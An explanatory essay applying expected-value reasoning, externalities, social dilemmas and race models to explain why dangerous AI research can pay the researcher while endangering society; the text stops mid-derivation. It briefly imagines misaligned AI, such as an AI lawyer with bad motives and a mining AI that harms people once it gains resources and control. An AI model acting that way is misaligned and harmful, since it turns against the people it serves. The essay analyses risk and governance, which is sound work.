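# Why a Dangerous AI Research Project Can Suit the Researcher but Not Society

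## What it means to judge a project individually or collectively

An AI research project affects both the people who carry it out and people who have no part in it. An individual evaluation judges the project by one person's interests, by her beliefs, or by the difference her own act makes. A collective evaluation judges it by its effects on everyone, or as something that a group does together. The two usually agree, but they can differ when a project carries a small chance of enormous harm, as many researchers think work on advanced AI does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four sources of risk: failure to control powerful AI systems, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and authoritarian rule that becomes permanent.

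### A job offer

Suppose a researcher has a job offer that would leave her $2 million better off than her next best option, but her work would add a one-in-a-million chance that everyone on Earth dies. If a life is worth $10 million, her own expected loss is only $10, so the job is well worth taking if she considers only her own interests. But 8 billion people each bear the same $10 loss. The total expected loss is $80 billion, 40,000 times her gain, which makes the job a terrible choice when everyone's interests count.

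The calculation uses expected values, found by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Nobody in the example will lose exactly 10 dollars, because each person will almost certainly lose nothing and will otherwise die. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström does the same calculation with deaths. He supposes that the release of one AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, which gives 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that number serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still argue about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

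The salary is not far-fetched. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, took that figure from the accounts of the British subsidiary of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; it includes share awards. Across the company, stock alone came to about 1.5 million dollars per worker, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. (These are totals, and the researcher's gain is only what she gets beyond her next best option, so it might take her more than a year to collect it.)

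The 10 million dollars is a rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person. The economist Charles Jones uses it in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), where it implies that an average American would pay 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1% chance of dying. American regulators now use higher figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives 14.2 million dollars for 2025, which would raise the researcher's own loss to 14 dollars and everyone's to about 114 billion, but would not change any verdict. Using an American figure for all 8 billion people is a moral choice, though, since people in poorer countries have less money to pay for safety.

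The example so far assumes that the project benefits only the researcher, but most research benefits other people too. If the project also brought other people benefits worth 100 billion dollars, the collective sum would be positive by about 20 billion. The project breaks even collectively when those benefits are worth about 80 billion dollars, or 10 dollars for each person alive.

Or suppose there are no such benefits, but there is a 99% chance that somebody equally able and careful would take the job if she refused. One way to judge her act is by its marginal effect, which is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. Her refusal would leave the risk unchanged in 99 cases out of 100, so the loss she adds falls to 1% of 80 billion dollars, or 800 million dollars, and her own share of it falls to ten cents.

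| Version of the offer | Her own interests | Everyone's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and risk only | Gains 2 million dollars, loses 10: accept | Loss of about 80 billion: refuse |
| Others also gain 100 billion dollars | Unchanged: accept | Gain of about 20 billion: accept |
| No gain to others, 99% chance that an equal takes the job | Gains 2 million dollars, loses 10 cents: accept | She adds a loss of about 798 million: refuse |

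Being 99% sure that someone would replace her makes the loss a hundred times smaller, but the remaining 800 million dollars is still 400 times her gain, so the verdict doesn't change. To reverse it, she would have to be at least 99.9975% sure. Even this comparison is generous to her, because it counts her salary as a gain to the world, when her employer would otherwise pay it to somebody else.

Being replaceable also reduces the good she does. If the project brings others 100 billion dollars and an equally capable researcher would have done the same work, she adds 1 billion of benefit and 800 million of loss. A researcher who credits herself with the whole benefit but only a hundredth of the risk has made an accounting mistake. How replaceable people in AI are, and whether replaceability should matter morally, are separate disputes.

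### Externalities and social dilemmas

Economists call the loss that the researcher leaves out of her private calculation an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who chooses it. Smoke from a factory is the standard example. Extinction is unusual because it also kills the person who causes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the textbook case, in which a third party bears the whole cost, with a race to build very capable AI, in which the disaster strikes every competitor as well. This doesn't solve the problem in the job example, because the researcher's own share of the loss is one part in 8 billion. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, concludes more generally that someone who risks humanity for private gain will take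 more risk than is best for society, even if she would hate to see humanity end.

Safety work has the same problem in reverse. A company that slows down to make its models safer bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to others. A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives this as a reason not to rely on developers' voluntary action alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

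An externality requires only one person whose action harms someone else, while a social dilemma requires several people who each do better by making a choice that leaves them all worse off if everyone makes it. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

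Two imaginary AI laboratories can stand in for the prisoners, and each can work carefully or hastily. A laboratory that works hastily gains 3 (in any unit), but it also adds to a shared danger, which creates an expected loss of 2 for each laboratory.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
| A is hasty | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

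If B is careful, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by taking care. If B is hasty, A gets −1 by hurrying and −2 by taking care. A does better by hurrying in either case, and so does B, so both end up with −1 when they could have had 0 by taking care. *Social Dilemmas*, a course text, defines the game by this order of preferences, from best to worst: defecting while the other cooperates, both cooperating, both defecting, and cooperating alone.

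Whether an act can be good for one person but bad for the group depends on the size of the gain. Write *g* for the private gain from a risky act, *c* for the expected cost to each person, and *n* for the number of people who bear it. The act benefits the person who does it when *g* is more than *c*, and it harms the group on balance when *g* is less than *n* times *c*. In the table, *c* is 2 and *n* times *c* is 4, so a gain of 3 is enough to benefit the person who acts but too small to benefit the group. If haste had brought a gain of only 1, both laboratories would have been careful out of self-interest. Grace, in an essay for Time, argues that AI could be like this, and that the best course for each developer might be to move slowly. The range is much wider in the job example, where any private gain between 10 dollars and 80 billion dollars makes the job good for the researcher and bad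 for the world.

The same formula can show whether AI researchers are themselves in a social dilemma. With the invented numbers, they mostly are not. Each such job costs every researcher 10 dollars in expected value, so it would take more than 200,000 jobs to outweigh the 2 million dollars each researcher gained. Until then, the researchers all come out ahead and the rest of humanity loses. This is an externality, but it poses no dilemma among the researchers who cause it. An agreement among them would not fix it, because they would have no selfish reason to sign. Competition could create a dilemma if rivals' gains from haste cancel out, as advantages in a race tend to do. Jones, in an interview with Gilson (2026), describes the AI laboratories as caught in "a classic prisoner's dilemma". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more guarded, arguing that competition need not reduce safety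 because legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all alter the outcome.

The dilemma doesn't require selfishness. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the payoffs can stand for any goals. Two laboratories that each want only to cure a different disease could still both defect, and each would then make less progress toward its cure than if both had cooperated.

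### What is prudent and what is right

An act is prudent if it serves the interests of the person who does it. Given the numbers above, taking the job is plainly prudent, but whether it is right is a separate moral question.

The distinction between individual and collective evaluation is separate from the distinction between prudence and morality. A researcher who cares only about other people, and who asks what difference it would make to them if she took the job, is making an individual evaluation on moral grounds. An industry association that looks for the policy most profitable to all its members is making a collective evaluation, and its reasons need not be moral.

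On one way of counting, the researcher would turn the job down even if she cared very little about strangers. If nobody would replace her and the project benefits no one else, she need only give a stranger's loss 1/40,000 of the weight she gives her own. If there is a 99% chance that someone would replace her, the weight need only be 1/400. This seems to suggest that only an extremely callous person would take the job.

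But few people add up their concern for others person by person. Someone may care about humanity's survival as a single thing that matters, say, ten times as much as her own life. A one-in-a-million risk to it then matters to her as much as 100 dollars, and she takes the job. AI Impacts describes a developer of this kind, who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model in front of him will doom humanity. He values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career, so a 1% risk to that future matters less to him than a tenth of his career, and he goes ahead. Neither way of caring is obviously confused, and whether real researchers would take on dangerous projects depends heavily on which one they have.

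An act may also be wrong even when its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, because the people it endangers were not asked. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, whereas the head of an AI company, Häggström observes, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives may be at stake.

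### Four questions behind the verdicts

People can reach different verdicts on the same project because they differ over whose losses count, what to compare the project with, whose beliefs to use, and whether to judge one act or the conduct of a group.

Whose losses count depends partly on how selfish the judgment is and partly on whether it includes people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, only effects on existing people matter. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well. These terms follow *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Philosophers also use "person-affecting" for a view about procreation, which *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) states as the claim that, other things equal, we may create people who would have good lives but need not. Derek Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and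 Person-Affecting Principles* isolates the issue with a case in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that makes them unable to have children, and human history ends when they die. The question is whether that outcome is bad if nobody who ever lived lost by it.

Extinction by AI would be bad on both views, since it would kill everyone alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this alone justifies governments spending much more on prevention than they do now. But the two views differ greatly on the size of the loss. Häggström cites a conservative estimate of 10 million billion possible future people on this planet. If they count equally, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. The 100 billion dollars of benefits that justified the project earlier would then be about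 a million times too small.

A project's merits also depend on the alternative. The researcher might compare her job with a world in which nobody does the work, one in which someone equally capable does it, or one in which the same work happens two years later, after more testing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on AI risk for decades, objects to comparisons with a risk-free world. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) might prevent many of those deaths. He likens its development to dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. In the job example, the 8,000 expected deaths equal the number of people who now die every 68 minutes. If the researcher's work brought forward an end to all those deaths by that long, the lives saved would offset the expected deaths.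 That is a very large assumption, but a comparison with a risk-free world leaves out the possibility.

We have no record of past extinctions from which to calculate the one-in-a-million risk, and the published estimates concern AI as a whole, not single jobs. Jones takes 1% as his baseline and reports a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Häggström puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages. Suppose the researcher sincerely believes that her work adds a risk of one in 100 billion. The expected loss to the whole world is then $800,000, less than her salary, so she can take the job with a clear conscience. A colleague who believes the added risk is one in a million calculates an expected loss of $80 billion. Neither is selfish, and they may agree on every moral question. Since either can go ahead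 without the other's consent, the more optimistic one in effect decides for both, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

A collective evaluation has to use somebody's probabilities, and it is not obvious whether those should come from the developers, outside experts or the public. A lecture on the economics of extinction, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), acknowledges that expected values are hard to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities, but says they are still better than having no disciplined way to account for the loss.

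Finally, a risk that looks tolerable once may not be tolerable if taken repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because the risks accumulate. At 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

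Replacement further widens the gap between judging acts individually and judging them collectively. Suppose ten thousand researchers hold jobs like the one above, and for each there is a 99% chance that an equivalent researcher from outside the group would take the job if they declined it. Judged individually, each adds an expected loss of 800 million dollars, for a total of 8 trillion. Together, however, they run a risk of about 1% that everyone dies, which is an expected loss of about 800 trillion dollars. The other 792 trillion is not part of any one researcher's marginal difference, and people disagree about whether any of the ten thousand is responsible for it.

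## The case that private gain outweighs a risk shared by everyone

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that people with quite normal values, not just malicious or deranged ones, could build an AI system that they thought could end humanity. The system has to benefit the person who uses it. It has to bring only a chance of disaster, or a disaster distant enough for her to enjoy the benefit first. And she must not care overwhelmingly more about humanity's survival than about the rest of her life.

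### The hundred-dollar lawyer

In one of Grace's two examples, a customer who needs legal work can pay $10,000 for a human lawyer or $100 for an AI lawyer. The customer believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives, and that humanity is gradually losing control of its future as people hand more resources to such systems. She cares about this, but her own purchase would add very little to the problem, and she isn't willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid that small contribution.

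Suppose she values her own life at $10 million, the figure used in the job example, and humanity's survival at ten times that. She should then pay for the human lawyer only if hiring the AI would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 10,000. If all 8 billion lives are valued at the same rate as hers, the threshold drops to about one in 8 trillion. A purchase that raises the chance by an amount between those two figures is worth it to her but bad for the world.

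Suppose that 100 million people hire AI lawyers, and that each purchase adds one chance in 10 billion that everyone dies, for a total risk of 1%. Each customer's purchase costs her a tenth of a cent in expected loss of life, but everyone's purchases together cost her $100,000, about ten times what she saved. Even on purely selfish grounds, the customers would all be better off if none of them used the AI lawyer. The researchers in the job example had no such reason to cooperate, because there were fewer of them and each gained so much. Cheap, popular products are more likely to put their users in a true social dilemma.

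Companies can face the same temptation. Grace imagines an AI system that mines coal very aggressively. It might serve the mining company well for years, then harm the company's own people along with everyone else once it has enough resources and control.

### One chance in a hundred

Her other example is the developer mentioned earlier, who accepts a 1% risk of dooming humanity for the sake of his career. He believes models become dangerous at some scale but doesn't know which.

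There will be other models after this one, though. Suppose he thinks that exactly one of the next hundred models will be dangerous, but doesn't know which. The first carries a 1% risk. If it proves harmless, the second carries a risk of one in 99, and the risk keeps rising with each harmless model. Even if he values humanity's future ten times as much as his career, he will not stop until the risk of the next model reaches 10%, which happens when ten models are left. So he is willing to build the first ninety, and there is a 90% chance that the dangerous model is among them.

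That is a terrible plan by his own standards, because he takes a 90% chance of losing something worth ten careers in order to continue one. If he looked ahead, he would quit at the start. But if a hundred different developers build one model each, the first ninety can each go ahead without making this mistake, and humanity still has only a 10% chance of getting past the ninetieth model. Grace's example is therefore more convincing if it involves many developers rather than one with a long career.

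### What a safety researcher would give up

A researcher can also work on reducing the risk, usually for less pay. The value people put on small changes in their risk of death gives a rough idea of how much pay a purely self-interested researcher would give up to do this work.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone, including her. She gives her research a 5% chance of success, and success would lower the risk to 15%. On average, then, her work improves her chance of survival by a quarter of a percentage point. If she values her life at $10 million, that is worth $25,000 to her. But spending five years on a graduate stipend of $35,000 a year, instead of a junior programmer's salary of $123,000, would cost her $440,000. To make up for that loss, her work would have to cut the risk by 4.4 percentage points on average, more than a fifth of the total risk.

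Even the $25,000 is probably too high. If researchers' contributions added up, eighty people like her could remove the entire 20% risk, which seems very optimistic. And if success removed 5% of the existing risk, rather than five percentage points, her work would be worth only $5,000 to her. Well-paid people may value their lives at more than the standard figure, but even five times that figure would raise the $25,000 only to $125,000, still well below the cost.

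Concern for other people makes a bigger difference. If she cares about 150 people she knows, each a tenth as much as herself, that is equivalent to adding fifteen lives like hers to the one at stake. Her work is then worth $400,000 to her, nearly enough to cover the lost pay. If she also values each life at five times the standard figure, her work is worth $2 million to her, far more than the pay she would lose by taking the safety job. If she instead uses the standard figure but gives all 8 billion people the same weight as herself, it is worth $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

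The lost pay is uncertain too. An independent safety researcher who earns $90,000 and could have earned $250,000 elsewhere gives up $800,000 over five years. But a safety researcher at a rich AI company might give up little or nothing, in which case even a selfish person would have no financial reason to avoid the work. The calculation also leaves out the harm she might do in the better-paid job if that job is making AI more powerful. So it shows only that fear for their own lives is unlikely to make selfish people accept a large pay cut, not that they will avoid safety research.

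The same selfish people might support safety research if everyone had to pay for it. Suppose a safety programme cost every American $10,000 and lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points. At $10 million a life, each would get a benefit worth $20,000. But someone who paid $10,000 alone would get far less than a cent's worth of safety. This is a public goods problem. Everyone benefits from the work whether or not they pay for it, so too few people pay. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury lists this problem, along with losses that fall on later generations, among the reasons institutions probably spend too little on preventing extinction. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

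### When to release a dangerous system

Developers also have to decide how long to wait. Delay gives researchers time to make a superintelligent system safer, but humanity might meanwhile destroy itself in some other way, such as a nuclear war, that a safe superintelligence could have prevented. In a simple model of this choice, the system either kills everyone or makes humanity permanently safe, and only survival matters.

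Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that humanity survives until time *t* without superintelligence, and *r*(*t*) the chance that a system released at that time kills everyone. The overall chance of survival is

*S*(*t*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)).

Call the background danger *h*, so that *S* shrinks at a rate of *h* a year. A short delay lowers the first factor at that rate. It raises the second factor at the rate −*r*′/(1 − *r*), where *r*′ is the change in *r* per year, which is negative because the system is getting safer. Waiting helps as long as the second factor grows faster than the first one shrinks, so the best moment to release the system is when

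−*r*′/(1 − *r*) = *h*.

If the risk falls at a steady rate *g*, then −*r*′ equals *g* times *r*. Substituting this gives *gr* = *h*(1 − *r*), and the highest risk worth accepting is

*r* = *h*/(*h* + *g*).

Suppose *g* is 10% a year. If humanity as a whole faces a background danger of 0.1% a year, it should accept a risk of about 1%. A government that fears nuclear attack might estimate its own danger at closer to 1% a year. A person in her early seventies has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which a safe superintelligence might reduce to almost zero.

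| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Highest acceptable risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's | 0.1% | About 1% |
| A threatened government's | 1% | About 9% |
| A person's in her early seventies | 2.5% | 20% |

If the risk from AI is 20% today, the older person would release the system at once, while humanity would do best to wait about thirty years for the risk to fall to 1%. Waiting that long would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96% but cut hers from 80% to 47%, because she would probably die of something else first. The model even overstates her chance of surviving the wait, since it ignores that her risk of dying rises with age.

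Selfishness explains only part of this gap. The model counts her own death from any cause, but for humanity it counts only extinction. Roughly 0.8% of the people now alive die each year. If we wanted to keep as many of them alive as possible, and gave no weight to future people, we would use that figure for *h* and accept a risk of about 7%. Bostrom's more detailed timing models also start from deaths of this kind. So the step from 1% to 7% comes from a different view of whose losses count, and only the step from 7% to 20% comes from her being closer to death than the average person.

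A selfish young developer might be much more careful. In a rich country, a 25-year-old's chance of dying this year is around 0.1%, about the same as the danger assumed for humanity, so in the model her best choice is to wait almost as long as would be best for humanity. This is because the model considers only her fear of death and leaves out money and fame, which may well push her to hurry.

The results also depend heavily on *g*. If safety improved by only 2% a year, humanity's limit would rise to nearly 5% and the older person's to 56%.

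### The dangerous valley

If developers accept more risk than society would, safety research can backfire. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the dangerous valley problem. Alignment here means how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. Even selfish developers will not release a very badly aligned system, since a catastrophe would hurt them too and the system might not be much use. They will release a very well aligned one, and society will mostly be safe. The valley lies between these extremes, where a system is safe enough for its developers but not for everyone else.

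Suppose a developer will release any system with less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while society would accept only systems with less than a 1% chance.

| Chance of catastrophe if released | What the developer does | Risk to society |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Keeps it back | None |
| 5% | Releases it | 5%, too high |
| 0.5% | Releases it | 0.5%, acceptable |

A safety team that cuts a system's risk of catastrophe from 30% to 5% makes the world more dangerous if the company would release the system at 5% but not at 30%. More safety work would lower the risk enough that release no longer left society worse off, but the company has little commercial reason to fund it, because a product can be reliable enough to sell long before anyone has ruled out a rare catastrophe.

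The team did harm if the developer would otherwise have abandoned the system for good. But in the timing model, the developer waits until the risk falls to his own limit and then releases the system. If a new technique makes the system safer straight away, he releases it sooner, at a risk no higher than he would have accepted later, and humanity is better off. For the technique to backfire, someone else must have been about to make good use of the delay. A government might have been about to restrict such systems, for example. The danger is greatest when a more careful rival was about to finish a safer system and the technique lets a reckless developer overtake them.

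Guest and colleagues don't think this is a reason to give up on alignment. They rank the valley roughly third in importance among four ways alignment work could do harm, and expect such work to be very beneficial overall if institutions guard against these problems. They point out that a developer can also enter the valley by accident if he underestimates the risk, and that the danger can begin during training, before release.

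Their remedies address the gap between the two limits. A regulator could refuse to license a system that poses more risk than society accepts. Restricting large computing clusters and better protecting trained models from theft would leave fewer people able to push society into the valley. They also suggest a "windfall clause", under which developers would share out profits above some very high level. If that halved what the developer in the table stood to gain, his limit would fall from 10% to about 5%, which is still well above society's 1%.

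### How much people care about strangers

Grace's argument relies on people caring much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. Her evidence is that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. This shows that most people won't make large sacrifices to help strangers, but it is weaker evidence that they would put strangers in danger. Many people who would never give a stranger $10,000 would also refuse the same amount if taking it meant a 1% chance of killing someone.

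On the other hand, most of us drive, which puts strangers at a very small risk for our own convenience. A researcher who adds a one-in-a-million risk of dooming humanity may feel more like a driver than a would-be killer, even though that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A developer with a 1% chance of dooming humanity can't take much comfort from the comparison. So Grace's argument is most plausible for people who each add a tiny risk, and less so for the head of a large project, unless he has persuaded himself that the risk is small or that the work is good for the world.

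Some researchers do give up the private gain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), he said he left partly because the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about his colleagues, those who stayed are closer to Grace's developer. But one man's account of what others believe is weak evidence, and they may have stayed because they thought they could make AI safer.

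Part of Grace's case also gets weaker if disaster is only a few years away. Writing in 2022, she thought that in many scenarios the harm would be at least decades away, which would leave the developer plenty of time to enjoy his money. A developer who expects to die within four years has much less to gain.

### Whether developers would have to pay

The argument is also weak because private gain depends on the law. If developers had to pay for the harm they risked, fewer dangerous projects would be profitable.

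*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this for companies whose AI systems are vulnerable to cyberattack. Society's gain from a system is π − *epL*, where π is the company's expected profit, *p* is the chance of a breach, *L* is the company's loss from a breach, and *e* is outsiders' additional loss as a multiple of *L*. Suppose a company expects a $5 million profit from a system that has a 1% chance of a breach, which would cost the company $100 million and outsiders $900 million. The company deploys the system because it expects to profit, but outsiders' expected loss is $9 million, so society's expected net loss is $4 million. In the model, companies deploy at least as much AI as is best for society, and often more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that companies check their AI systems' work less when they are less exposed to liability, and that spending on checks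 falls toward the lowest possible level as that exposure approaches zero.

Current American penalties for the largest developers are small. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. These laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois will follow New York in fining a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's limit is $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

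The three states' definitions of catastrophic risk start at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fine of $1 million is a thousandth of that damage. It is also less than one day's revenue for any company that counts as a large developer, since the threshold is $500 million a year. The fines punish companies for breaking the rules and do not compensate victims, and the Illinois law gives victims no new right to sue. Victims might still be able to sue for negligence under older law, and the reports that companies now have to publish could help them. California's legislators acknowledged the limits of transparency in the law itself, writing that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

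Congress could make the penalties much larger. In the autumn of 2026, Representative Lori Trahan put forward a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Senate negotiators have also discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

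Liability works less well as the disaster gets bigger. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so it has little reason to care about the last $900 billion, and after an extinction there is nobody left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that developers put up money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. In its two-player model, a developer who fully counts his own ruin still deploys too early, because he leaves out the other player's ruin, which doubles the total loss. To correct this, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from global ruin, which no company or government could afford. Smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe releases.

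The paper suggests that the same faults in an AI system may cause both survivable disasters and extinction, so a developer who guards against one would also guard against the other. That is plausible for some faults, but liability would also encourage developers to focus on failures that survivors could sue over.

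## The case that competition to be first favours riskier methods

A researcher's private gain often depends on being first. The first team to publish a discovery gets most of the credit, and the first company to build a very capable AI might get most of the customers. This competition can benefit outsiders, because people who want to be first work hard and look for approaches that others have neglected. But it also gives competitors a reason to skip precautions that take time.

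### Credit and the choice of method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how scientists should divide themselves between two methods of solving a problem, and whether they would do so if each did what was best for herself. Scientists who only want to find the truth might all choose the more promising method, which is wasteful because the tenth person to work on one method often adds less than the first person to work on the other. Scientists who want credit have a reason to spread out, since they face less competition on a method that few others are using.

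Suppose ten researchers are looking for a cure, and only one of two methods can work. Each person on method A adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a cure, up to 60% with six people. Each person on method B adds 7 points, up to 35% with five people. Everyone on the successful method is equally likely to find the cure, and whoever finds it gets all the credit.

If all ten choose A, each has a 6% chance of the credit. Anyone who moves to B gets a 7% chance, so moving improves their odds. A second person moves for the same reason. The eight people left on A then have a 7.5% chance each, so nobody else wants to leave.

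| | People on A | People on B | Chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 10 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone seeks credit | 8 | 2 | 74% |
| Best for the group | 6 | 4 | 88% |

Self-interest gets the group only halfway to the best division, because two of the eight people on A add nothing to the chance of a cure but take a share of the credit that would otherwise go to their colleagues.

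In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever is first, even if someone else makes the same discovery soon afterwards. Society gains very little from the second discovery, so he thought it made sense not to reward it.

Now suppose method B involves growing a dangerous virus. A cure would be worth $1 billion to the world, so each person on B adds $70 million of expected benefit. But each also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak that would cost outsiders $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million, so nobody should work on B. Two people still will, because the danger to outsiders doesn't change the researchers' chances of getting the credit. The world is then an expected $60 million worse off than if they had stayed on A.

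If method A had been the dangerous one, though, the desire for credit would have drawn two people away from it and made everyone safer. So rewarding the first discovery doesn't always push people towards danger, but it does when the dangerous method is faster.

Suppose two teams are on course to make the same discovery on the same day, and the credit is worth $1 million to the winner. A team that skips a safety check will finish a week sooner and almost certainly win, which raises its expected gain from $500,000 to nearly $1 million. Having the discovery a week sooner is worth $1 million to the world, but if skipping the check also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion accident, the world loses an expected $5 million. If the other team skips the check too, each team's expected gain returns to $500,000, and the expected loss from accidents doubles to $10 million.

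Strevens's argument has an awkward consequence. If the second discovery is worth little because it comes only a week after the first, then the winner has given the world only a week's benefit, yet it gets the credit for the whole discovery.

### Rushed work in structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this kind of competition affects research quality. They studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by firing X-rays at a protein crystal and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal and the model generally gives a better result. Scientists deposit their structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which checks how precise each one is and how well it fits the experimental data. These checks make it possible to measure the quality of the work separately from the importance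 of the protein.

In Hill and Stein's model, a project is worth *P* × *Q*(*m*), where *P* is its scientific potential and *Q*(*m*) is its quality after *m* months of work. The scientist multiplies this by the share of credit she expects and discounts it for delay. Because *P* multiplies the whole payoff, it doesn't directly affect how long she should work. A scientist with no rivals would take as much care over an important protein as over an obscure one. But important proteins attract rivals, and a scientist who thinks someone may beat her to publication will stop sooner. The model therefore predicts lower-quality work on more important problems.

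Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 protein structures. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the work, using only facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, up from roughly 6%. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

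Quality might be lower for important proteins because their structures are harder to work out, but adjusting for size and complexity made little difference. Hill and Stein also looked at government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell with importance in these groups too, but less steeply. If difficulty explains all of the decline in these groups, competition accounts for a drop in quality of about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as conservative.

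They also ran a survey experiment in several fields, randomly varying how much competition researchers believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do, but here the survey answers agree with the database.

The damage was expensive but mostly repairable. Other scientists later produced better versions of many of the rushed structures, at a total cost that Hill and Stein put at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to dangerous research, since a low-quality protein structure wastes money but doesn't kill anyone, and an extinction can't be reversed. But the pressure on these biologists was fairly mild. Teams that lose a race get 21% fewer citations, according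 to Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), so the runner-up keeps most of the credit. An AI company that expects the winner to take nearly everything has a stronger reason to rush.

### A race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models such a race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

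A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

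*s* = μ/(*en*),

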